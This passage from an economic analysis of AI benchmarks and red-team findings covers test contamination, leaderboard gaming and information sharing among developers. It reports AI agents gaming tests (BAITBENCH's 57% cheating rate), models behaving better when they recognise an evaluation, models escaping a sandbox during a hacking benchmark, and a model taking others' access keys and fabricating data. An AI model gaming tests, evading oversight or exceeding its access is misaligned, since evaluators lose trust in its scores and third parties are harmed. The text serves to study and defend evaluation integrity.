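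An organiser that publishes the questions but hides the answers can do the marking itself, but this is a weak form of exclusion because a developer that can afford experts can pay them to solve the questions.

A held-out test set, which developers never see, is better protected. Scale AI, for example, keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboard private. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) warns that this gives the curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. It also shows how the choice of questions can distort results. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five particular models had all failed. This put those five at a disadvantage against any later model, and outsiders can object to such a selection rule only if they know about it.

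Private questions may also measure something slightly different from what they are labeled as measuring. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which developers, funders, consumers and a regulator respond to benchmark scores. It compares each score with how well the model served the consumers whose needs best matched the test. In the simulation, replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap between the two on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three.

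One of the three was a clinical reasoning test that mainly measured knowledge. The private version gave more credit for reasoning, which the simulated developers were better at. Scores therefore rose even though the models were no more useful to doctors. When the private questions had the same mix of skills as the public ones, the gap didn't widen consistently on any benchmark.

Dave and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation and did not test whether real private benchmarks have them. But if a private benchmark did have them, outsiders would have trouble noticing without seeing the questions.

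Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise in which testers keep questions secret until they use them, then retire some each round and release them for inspection. Before a test, the testers would publish a hash of the questions, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes them. This would restore much of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents, but somebody would have to keep paying for new questions.

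### When the rules are secret too

Governments can exclude people more thoroughly than companies can. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs US agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model did. According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers can't opt out of this part, although most of the system is voluntary.

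A hacking test may contain working methods of attack, which is a good reason to hide the questions but not much of a reason to hide how the testing process works. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between transparency about questions, which makes contamination more likely, and transparency about procedures, which helps outsiders hold the testers to account. They recommend keeping the questions secret and publishing the rules on who writes them, how the testers check for contamination and when they retire old questions.

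The US government has kept much of the procedure secret as well. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

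Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. In a letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, a coalition accepts that some details may have to stay secret but asks for the standards, requirements and structure.

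Keeping the rules from another developer looks like the needless exclusion typical of club goods, since the government would lose almost nothing by sharing them. The exact threshold is a harder case, because a developer could use it to train a model that scores just below it.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, which have security clearance and don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decisions. This would preserve secrecy while adding at least one independent check.

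### Why a private producer stops early

The owner of a test can restrict access to its questions and still produce a public good, because anyone can use the scores once they are published. Buyers can use them to choose better products, and regulators can use them to spot dangerous models, without paying the people who wrote the questions.

Esposito and Zhang model what this does to investment in a test's validity, meaning how precisely its scores reflect a model's real quality. A private producer receives only a share α (alpha) of the social value, which is the test's appropriability. If B is validity, I is investment, V is social value and C is cost, investment should stop, or will stop, where:

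- Social optimum: V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)
- Private producer: α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Suppose that once I has been invested in a dataset, the next unit of investment is worth 10 − I to society and costs I. The best level of investment for society is 5, where 10 − I = I. A producer that captures a quarter of the value stops at 2, where 0.25 × (10 − I) = I. Society then gains 16 after costs, instead of the 25 it would gain at the best level. The producer would invest 5 only if someone else paid three quarters of the cost.

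If harder questions make validity more expensive, the producer supplies a smaller share of the optimum. If the marginal cost doubles to 2I, the optimum falls to 3.3 and the private level to 1.1, so the producer supplies a third of the optimum rather than two fifths.

Underinvestment is an assumption of the model, not a finding, because it follows directly from setting α below 1. Esposito and Zhang have no estimate of α and list it among the questions for future research. They also don't know what another hard question is worth to society, so they can't use the model to tell whether the real shortfall is large or small.

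They identify a second problem that more spending wouldn't fix. Companies want tests that make their models look good and can influence which abilities a test measures, so there could be too few independent benchmarks and too many flattering ones.

### Who pays in practice

New benchmarks appear almost daily, according to Vintar and colleagues, so there is no general shortage. Many come from academics, who receive credit for publishing them. More than 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed to BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. But Wohnig and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers value work on datasets less than work on models, and that benchmarks stagnate once interest fades. Academic credit probably encourages researchers to write new tests more than it encourages them to keep old ones accurate.

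Supply is also uneven across languages. Most tests are in English, and evaluators often use translations of them for other languages. Tests designed for other languages come from varied sources. An Italian benchmark has 10,000 questions from exams set by public bodies, and a Polish project asks volunteers to donate culturally specific pictures. This uneven supply fits the alpha model if developers earn little from smaller languages, though English may also dominate because so many AI researchers use it.

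Governments pay for some tests of dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, runs cybersecurity evaluations, and the NSA will assess hacking abilities under the June order. Philanthropies also support research on evaluation. Dave and colleagues received money from the MacArthur Foundation, Good Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and US government agencies.

Other evaluators sell their services to the developers they assess, which brings in money but creates a conflict of interest. If an evaluator charges for each submission, for instance, a rich developer can submit many versions of a model and publicise only the best result. A group of outside evaluators has proposed rules on model access, payments that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

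### What OpenAI got for its money

Epoch approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. The public learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored less than 2%.

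Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a slightly different account, in which Epoch had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

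OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It can see the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. Other developers can therefore see how their models score but can't train their models on the problems. In 2026 OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

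Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development. Commenters on LessWrong replied that access would be valuable even without training, because a developer could run the test on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raised the score. A sponsor therefore has a reason to want the questions themselves and not just a score for each finished model.

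The set of 50 problems was supposed to allow an independent check. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Romer, called this check an illusion because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the problems in advance. Epoch's lead mathematician believed that o3's score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. Romer disagreed, arguing that in a winner-take-all market a lie only has to work until the company has an unbeatable lead.

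Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word for a result that mattered to its reputation, although the episode provides no evidence that the company cheated. Epoch could have avoided some of the damage by disclosing the arrangement from the start, but that would not have given other developers equal access.

Privileged access may still be better than no test. In the alpha example, if it raises the sponsor's share of the value from a quarter to two thirds, the sponsor invests 4 units instead of 2, and society's gain rises from 16 to 24. But if doubts about the scores reduce that gain by more than 8, a smaller independent test would be better.

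### When developers build tests for themselves

Developers need good tests, so they may supply enough of them without help. Besiroglu made part of this case, writing that labs benefit greatly from uncontaminated test sets. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath supports it, as do the tests of dangerous abilities that some developers use in deciding whether to release a model. In Olson's terms, developers may be a privileged group.

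But the alpha model predicts that developers will build some tests and stop too early, as the producer in the example does at 2 units. The fact that companies fund some tests is therefore weak evidence that there are enough.

Developers also have reasons to keep their own tests private, which leads to duplication. Suppose four developers each receive a quarter of a test's total value. If each builds its own 2-unit version, together they pay 8 for tests worth 18, a net gain of 10. A single shared test of the same quality would bring a net gain of 16, and an ideal shared test 25. Esposito and Zhang describe similar waste among businesses that use AI, which separately pay for testing and human review without adding to a common stock of tests. Running the tests costs extra. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running one coding benchmark on a single model can cost thousands of dollars.

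A developer's private test, even an excellent one, may not meet other people's needs. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes tests that help engineers improve a model from those that help buyers choose one, help operators and regulators judge whether it is ready for use, or help researchers understand what it can do. A developer has a strong reason to pay for the first kind, but much less reason to pay for an independent test that could lead a regulator to delay its product.

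## Benchmark integrity: how tests lose meaning through use

Once somebody has paid for a test, others can copy its questions without depriving anyone of them, but they can use up the test's ability to distinguish good models from bad ones.

Suppose half of all models are safe enough for some task. On one test, 90% of the safe models pass and 10% of the unsafe ones do, so a model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. Then some developers train unsafe models on the questions, and 60% of the unsafe models pass. A model that passes now has only a 60% chance of being safe. Readers who can't tell which developers trained on the questions will discount every pass, including those of developers who never saw the questions.

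A widely shared test is a common-pool resource. It is prone to overuse because a developer that games it bears only part of the harm from the test's lost credibility, and everyone else bears the rest.

### Questions that leak into training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so a public test can enter the training data by accident. In an audit that Wohnig and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly filled in 57% of the answers that the auditors had blanked out of MMLU questions, well above chance. The questions are still public, although GPT-4 is now several generations old.

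Leakage can greatly raise a score. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that researchers deliberately built to cheat. It scored 96.2% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the leaderboard they used. The experiment does not show how often developers cheat this way.

Some tests may already be contaminated when they are released. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than a third reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

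*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping a test set secret prevents only direct leakage of the questions. A secret genetics test written from published case reports is compromised if the model was trained on those reports, and a forecasting question is compromised if the training data include the outcome. New questions may also follow a familiar template. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

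In the fifth kind, the model finds the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web or reading the project history of the code it must fix. In an extreme case in July 2026, models taking a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

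Some of these problems do not come from overuse. The genetics test had its weakness before anyone ran it, so it needed a better design, and limiting access would not have protected it.

Outsiders usually can't check for contamination because developers of closed models don't reveal their training data. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine 41 documents, about half of them evaluation papers and the rest releases from seven organisations. None addressed all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed about which categories applied, so the breakdown by category deserves little weight.

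### Keeping the best of many scores

Repeated use can make a test's scores misleading even if the developer never sees the questions. Suppose a developer tries 27 variants of a model on a 500-question test, and each variant has a true accuracy of 50%. By chance, each score will typically differ from 50% by about 2.2 percentage points (the standard deviation, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500)). If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations too high, so the developer can announce a score of about 54.5%.

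With three variants, the expected excess is 1.9 points. The excess also shrinks because real variants of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their scores were 0.75, the excess from 27 variants would fall by half, to a little over two points.

Meta tested 27 private variants on a popular leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Volunteers on the site type in a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site converts the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few large developers test variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Google had 10 private variants in early 2025. The researchers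 found no private variants from academic labs.

Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance would produce a gap like this, and picking the higher rating is therefore misleading. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

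On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of comparisons, so differences that are tiny in practice can change a model's rank. How much 27 variants would add is less clear, because Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in few comparisons. Their stake in the leaderboard is a reason for some caution about their tone, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on that stake.

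The votes are rivalrous too, because a volunteer comparing two of Meta's private variants isn't comparing anyone else's models. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

### Learning from each score

A developer can damage a benchmark much more by using each score to decide what to submit next than by only picking the top scorer from a list.

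*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares the two situations. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n questions, the largest error among the scores grows like √(log k / n). Because of the logarithm, extra models add fairly little error. In the example, going from 27 variants to 729 raises the expected excess from 4.5 points to only about 7. But if the developer chooses each submission in light of earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n), so the number of questions has to grow in proportion to the number of submissions to keep the scores accurate.

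*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this. Suppose the test consists of 500 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 500 lists of random guesses and discards those that score below 50%. Each remaining list does slightly better than chance on these questions. The attacker then answers each question with the majority vote of the remaining lists. The vote will score about 71%, compared with about 57% for the best single list, even though the attacker knows none of the answers and would get 50% on fresh questions. With only 27 submissions, the vote would score about 55%, hardly better than the best single list.

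Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the best score is 62% and the margin is one point. A submission that scores 62.6% leaves the published score at 62%, while one that scores 63.4% raises it to 63%, after rounding. A leaderboard that starts at 50% can rise at most 50 times, however many submissions it receives, so the attacker can't learn much from it.

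In the voting attack, even without a margin, only about seven of the 500 random lists would set a new record, so the attacker would have about seven useful lists instead of 250. In general, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. This is worse than √(log k / n), which Blum and Hardt prove is the best any leaderboard can guarantee, but the bound again depends only on the logarithm of the number of submissions.

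They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting, so the result suggests that the rule does little harm, but not that the contest needed it. One drawback is that a developer may not find out about a real improvement of half a point.

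The Ladder also depends on everyone agreeing on what "best" means. Language-model leaderboards often report results on many tasks, and a model can set a record for some mixture of tasks without improving on the overall average. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that having many criteria can undo the Ladder's protection. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is around that logarithm, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions instead.

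They then attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. Their fake models sent each question at random to one of two existing models, and a final fake combined the most promising of these by majority vote. In one setup, the leaderboard showed a submission's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The final fake then came first on the attacked questions but not on held-out ones in 95.2% of trials. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall average, this happened in 48.5% of trials. On one of the benchmarks, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rates to 66.8% and 8.4%.

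These attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than Meta's 27. They show that the leaderboards are vulnerable, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### How much damage reuse has done

The most reassuring evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been reusing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

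Scores fell less for later models than for older ones. Overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern, because later models had benefited from more years of tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one went from 88.5% to 77.5%. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation.

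Blum and Hardt's theory suggests one reason. Researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses another explanation in connection with AI research agents. It depends on how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who hasn't seen the test results. If years of tuning amount to choosing one of 1,000 recipes that the expert could have listed beforehand, the mild √(log k / n) formula applies with k = 1,000, even though the researchers chose adaptively.

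In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, three of them language tasks, to compare choosing training settings on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test set itself. Tuning on the test set raised scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than other sources of chance variation, and rankings barely changed when everyone did it. Comparisons become unfair when one developer tunes on the test set and another doesn't.

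The language models in this study had at most 142 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and each search tried only 30 settings, far fewer than a large developer can try. Stable rankings are also less reassuring for safety than for competition. If a regulator requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests and tuning adds three percentage points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but a model that actually refuses only 92% will pass.

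AI agents now do some of the tuning, and they don't always behave like careful researchers. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) told seven agents to raise a public test score on small prediction tasks. Each task contained a shortcut that would raise the score without improving performance on hidden data. AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating. In most of those runs, the agents had named the shortcut or questioned their own method.

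Agents cheated far more often on the two tasks where the training data gave away test answers, doing so in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs. The third task was the closest to adaptive overfitting, because its data were pure noise and agents could improve their scores only by fitting the public answers. They cheated in 16.3% of runs on that task, though the judges also disagreed most about these runs.

The worst cases in the theory seem to require either an attacker or a very large number of submissions. None of these studies measures how much ordinary reuse has inflated the scores of leading language models, so the history of image recognition gives grounds for optimism that the inflation is small but doesn't prove it.

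### Training for the test's format

A developer can also raise its model's score by training on material that resembles the test. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this to coaching for an IQ test. People who practise the components of the test get better at them, but their scores become less useful for predicting how well they will do at other things.

Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, then tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely resembles the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Access to this data is very uneven. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received less than 30% combined.

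None of this requires cheating. If Arena questions were typical of what customers ask, training on them would be a sensible way to improve the product. But the models in this experiment did not improve elsewhere, which suggests that much of their gain was specific to the format.

Testers can check whether a model has learned a skill or only the test's pattern by changing the format while keeping the skill the same. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers decide on the changes before scoring, such as new names and numbers, and then report the original and altered scores side by side. A large drop on the altered version would suggest that the model had learned only the pattern.

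### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Angulo and colleagues exclude this from their five kinds of contamination because no information about the answers reaches the model, but it may be the most serious problem for a safety test.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of test situations, testers will observe a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the observed rate will drop to about 1.5%. The model will look almost twice as safe, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

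Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra quotes a finding that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. These signs don't establish how much that knowledge changed its behaviour, which testers would need to know to correct the score.

Overuse only partly explains why models recognize tests. If developers train models on published descriptions and transcripts of safety tests, each publication may make similar tests easier to spot, including new ones with secret questions. But a more perceptive model might also notice that a scenario is artificial without having read about any test. Limiting access to old tests would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for more realistic scenarios.

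### When models outgrow a test

Sometimes a test stops being useful because models have become good at what it measures, which is called saturation. The scores are accurate, but they no longer tell the leading models apart. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats saturation as a separate problem from validity and random variation in scores.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored less than 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to results from the foundation that Mowshowitz quotes.

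That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, behind the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The test is therefore saturated for Astra on the adapted setup but still distinguishes the two models on the standard one. Scores depend on the setup as well as the model, so comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would wrongly suggest that Astra does better on the standard setup.

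Saturation doesn't fit the common-pool model. Even if only one developer had ever used ARC-AGI-3, that developer's models could have become too capable for the test to measure. One developer's perfect score also doesn't make the test less informative about a weaker model, so rationing access would not have preserved the test's usefulness.

Saturation and overfitting can produce similar scores, though. *Line Goes Up?* treats the speed at which new benchmarks saturate as a sign of overfitting, but rapid real progress would produce the same curve. New questions of the same kind can help distinguish the two, because scores should stay high if the ability is real and fall if the model relied on leaked questions. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, which Recht and colleagues found surprisingly difficult to achieve even with the original instructions.

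*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* proposes choosing questions to match each model's level, as some adaptive exams do for people. This makes better use of the hardest questions and can postpone saturation, but it can't help once a model answers all of those questions correctly.

### Rules for a shared test

Users of a common pool need rules that someone can enforce. For tests, that depends mainly on whether the owner can act alone.

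| Rule | Who can enforce it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the questions | The owner, at least until the first run | Leaked source material, familiar formats, answers found during the test |
| Limit submissions | The leaderboard's operator, if it knows who is submitting | Extra accounts, practice on public questions |
| Publish every score | The leaderboard's operator | Variants that developers test elsewhere |
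| Mark test files | Developers, on their own training data | Paraphrases and copies without the marker |
| Replace the questions | The owner, if it can afford new ones | Familiar formats, recognition of tests |

When a model runs on its developer's computers, testing it with hidden questions means sending them to the developer, who could keep them. Singh and colleagues point out that developers can collect Arena prompts this way. A contract can forbid a developer to keep the questions, but the benchmark's owner will have trouble checking that the developer complies.

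Wohnig and colleagues propose running every model in the same sealed environment and recording everything that goes in and out. This would also make it harder for a model to look up answers, if the seal holds. But a developer would have to hand over its model or let outsiders supervise its machines, and the benchmark's owner can't impose this on a developer that refuses. Angulo and colleagues add that testers need to check each run separately, because a test that was secure last month may not be with a new model and new tools.

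Submission limits are easier to enforce, as long as the operator can identify the participants. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that even with the Ladder, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. In an open contest, anyone with several email addresses can exploit this. It should be less of a problem with leading AI developers, since there are few of them and an operator usually deals with them directly. But leaderboard limits cannot stop a developer from privately running a public test thousands of times.

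Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each developer about three private variants at a time and forbidding it to withdraw any score. In the example of the 27 variants, a limit of three in total would cut the expected excess from 4.5 points to 1.9. Publishing all 27 scores would work even better, because readers could see that they clustered around 50% and that the winner was probably lucky. Publishing them takes almost no effort, and the operator can make it a condition of entry without anyone's permission.

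The operator can also restrict what each score reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an alternative to the Ladder in which a researcher measures a result on training data, then asks whether it holds on the hidden data. If the two results roughly agree, the researcher learns only that. If they don't, the system returns a figure with random noise added. Software can enforce this, but developers would get vaguer feedback, and the leaderboard would be less useful to buyers who want detailed results for each task.

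Markers are the weakest of the rules. A test's creator puts a distinctive string of characters in its files and asks developers to remove any document containing it from their training data. This helps developers that want to avoid accidental contamination, but others can ignore the request. The string is also lost when someone copies the questions without it or rewrites them. If a model can recite the string, its developer probably trained on a marked file, but failure to recite it doesn't prove that the developer kept the test out of the training data.

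Replacing the questions is the only one of these rules that restores a worn-out test, and the owner can do it without anyone's cooperation. In the voting attack, replacing all 500 questions after every 50 submissions would reduce the false gain from 21 points to about 7, but it would take 5,000 questions instead of 500. Scores from different rounds also may not be comparable. On ImageNet, changing the test set alone lowered scores by more than 11 points, which someone unaware of the change could have mistaken for a serious decline. Retesting some older models in each round would help distinguish changes in difficulty from changes in the models.

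Asking for good conduct does little. Prasad and colleagues gave half of their runs an explicit rule against exploiting leaks and similar shortcuts, and cheating fell by only 6.2 percentage points, to 54%. Companies have more to lose than an AI agent does, so penalties might work better on them. Wohnig and colleagues propose disqualifying anyone responsible for a proven leak. For a closed model, the developer usually holds the evidence needed to prove one.

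## Red-team findings: knowledge of a system's flaws

Red-teaming means deliberately searching an AI system for ways it fails or can be misused. A typical finding is that a chatbot's safeguards don't work against a certain kind of request. Such a finding loses value if an attacker learns of it too early, much as a test question does if a developer sees it too early.

Any number of defenders can use a red-team finding at once, because one developer's repair doesn't stop another from making the same repair. But defenders and attackers are rivals. The finding is less useful to defenders if attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has repaired it, because defenders may then act too late, and it is of little use to attackers once defenders have repaired the flaw. The finder can keep the finding secret at first, but nobody can take it back after publication. What kind of good it is therefore depends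 on who knows about it and whether a fix exists.

| Who knows | Class | Predicted problem |
|---|---|---|
| The finder alone | Club good with one member | Others stay exposed or pay to find the same flaw |
| A sharing group | Club good | Outsiders stay exposed |
| Everyone, before a fix | Common-pool resource | Attackers use it before defenders can |
| Everyone, after a fix | Public good | Too little searching, because readers don't pay for it |

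### When it pays to tell others

Suppose a flaw costs 4 to find, and knowing about it is worth 3 to each of five labs. No lab will search for it alone, although the knowledge is worth 15 to the five together.

If one lab finds the flaw anyway, telling the other four yields a benefit of 12. If sharing within the group carries a 10% chance of a leak that does harm of 50, the expected harm is 5, so sharing is still worthwhile. Publishing immediately would also tell the other four, but it would do the full harm of 50. Once a fix has cut that harm to 5, publishing is worthwhile too. But if the finder has already told the other labs, the benefit of publishing must come from outsiders, and two who gain 3 each would be enough.

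Waiting for a fix is also risky, because attackers may find the flaw themselves. If they have a 5% chance of doing so each month, the expected harm is 2.5 for a one-month wait and 23 for a twelve-month wait. Waiting twelve months is still better than publishing at once, but a slow repair greatly increases the expected harm.

The same numbers give a rough guide to how large the group should be. A 10% risk of a leak from telling four labs averages 2.5% per lab, or 1.25 in expected harm. Admitting another lab is worthwhile if that lab gains more than 1.25. This resembles Buchanan's swimming club, where each new member adds crowding instead of the risk of a leak.

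A lab that finds a flaw gains nothing by telling its rivals, so it needs something in return. Suppose each of the five labs finds a different flaw and shares it. Leaving leaks aside, each lab spends 4 and gains 15, for a net gain of 11. A lab that doesn't search but hears about the other four flaws has a net gain of 12. A lab therefore does better by free-riding, unless the group stops sharing findings with members that contribute none. A sharing group can do this because its findings are excludable, whereas readers of published research can free-ride forever.

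### Does sharing replace a firm's own work?

Economists studied this problem in computer security long before AI developers faced it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that learn from one another's security work. Each firm can reach a given level of security more cheaply, so it spends less. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on how much the firms cut back. Without a further incentive, each firm prefers to receive information and give none.

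*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) was more optimistic. In its model, which adds competition for customers, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable for larger firms and for firms with similar products, and the leading AI developers fit both descriptions fairly well.

The models differ on whether a rival's information replaces a firm's own work or makes that work more productive. Both effects seem likely in AI. A report that a safeguard fails saves the recipient the work of discovering the failure, but it also gives the recipient a reason to spend money on retraining and retesting its model.

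### What developers tell one another

The main information-sharing group for AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

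The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names only six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve defences or design tests. This rule should reassure a company that fears giving its rivals a commercial advantage, although the company would have trouble proving that a rival had broken it.

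The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards). The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. But it doesn't say how many findings were shared or who contributed them, so outsiders can't tell whether some members are free-riding.

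Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more public exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. In one of OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

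Results like these help customers and researchers compare models without helping attackers much. A two-way exchange also discourages free-riding, since either company can stop if the other does. But each company has a reason to be gentle with its rival, because the rival will soon publish a report on that company's models.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that by September 2026 the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Competition law can hinder such work, because talks about flaws could turn into an agreement about when to release products. Lehane didn't think the companies needed a waiver, but US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological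 threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

The three companies also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could make cooperation more regular, but the companies would still decide how much to tell everyone else.

### Reporting incidents

A public report of an AI system's misbehaviour is a public good that embarrasses its publisher, so theory predicts that developers will release too few. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a voluntary procedure for such reports and published six (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). One describes a model that searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings data it couldn't obtain.

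Any OpenAI employee can flag a safety incident. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, will take longer. These deadlines would be a big improvement, since one of the six disclosed incidents dated from the previous October.

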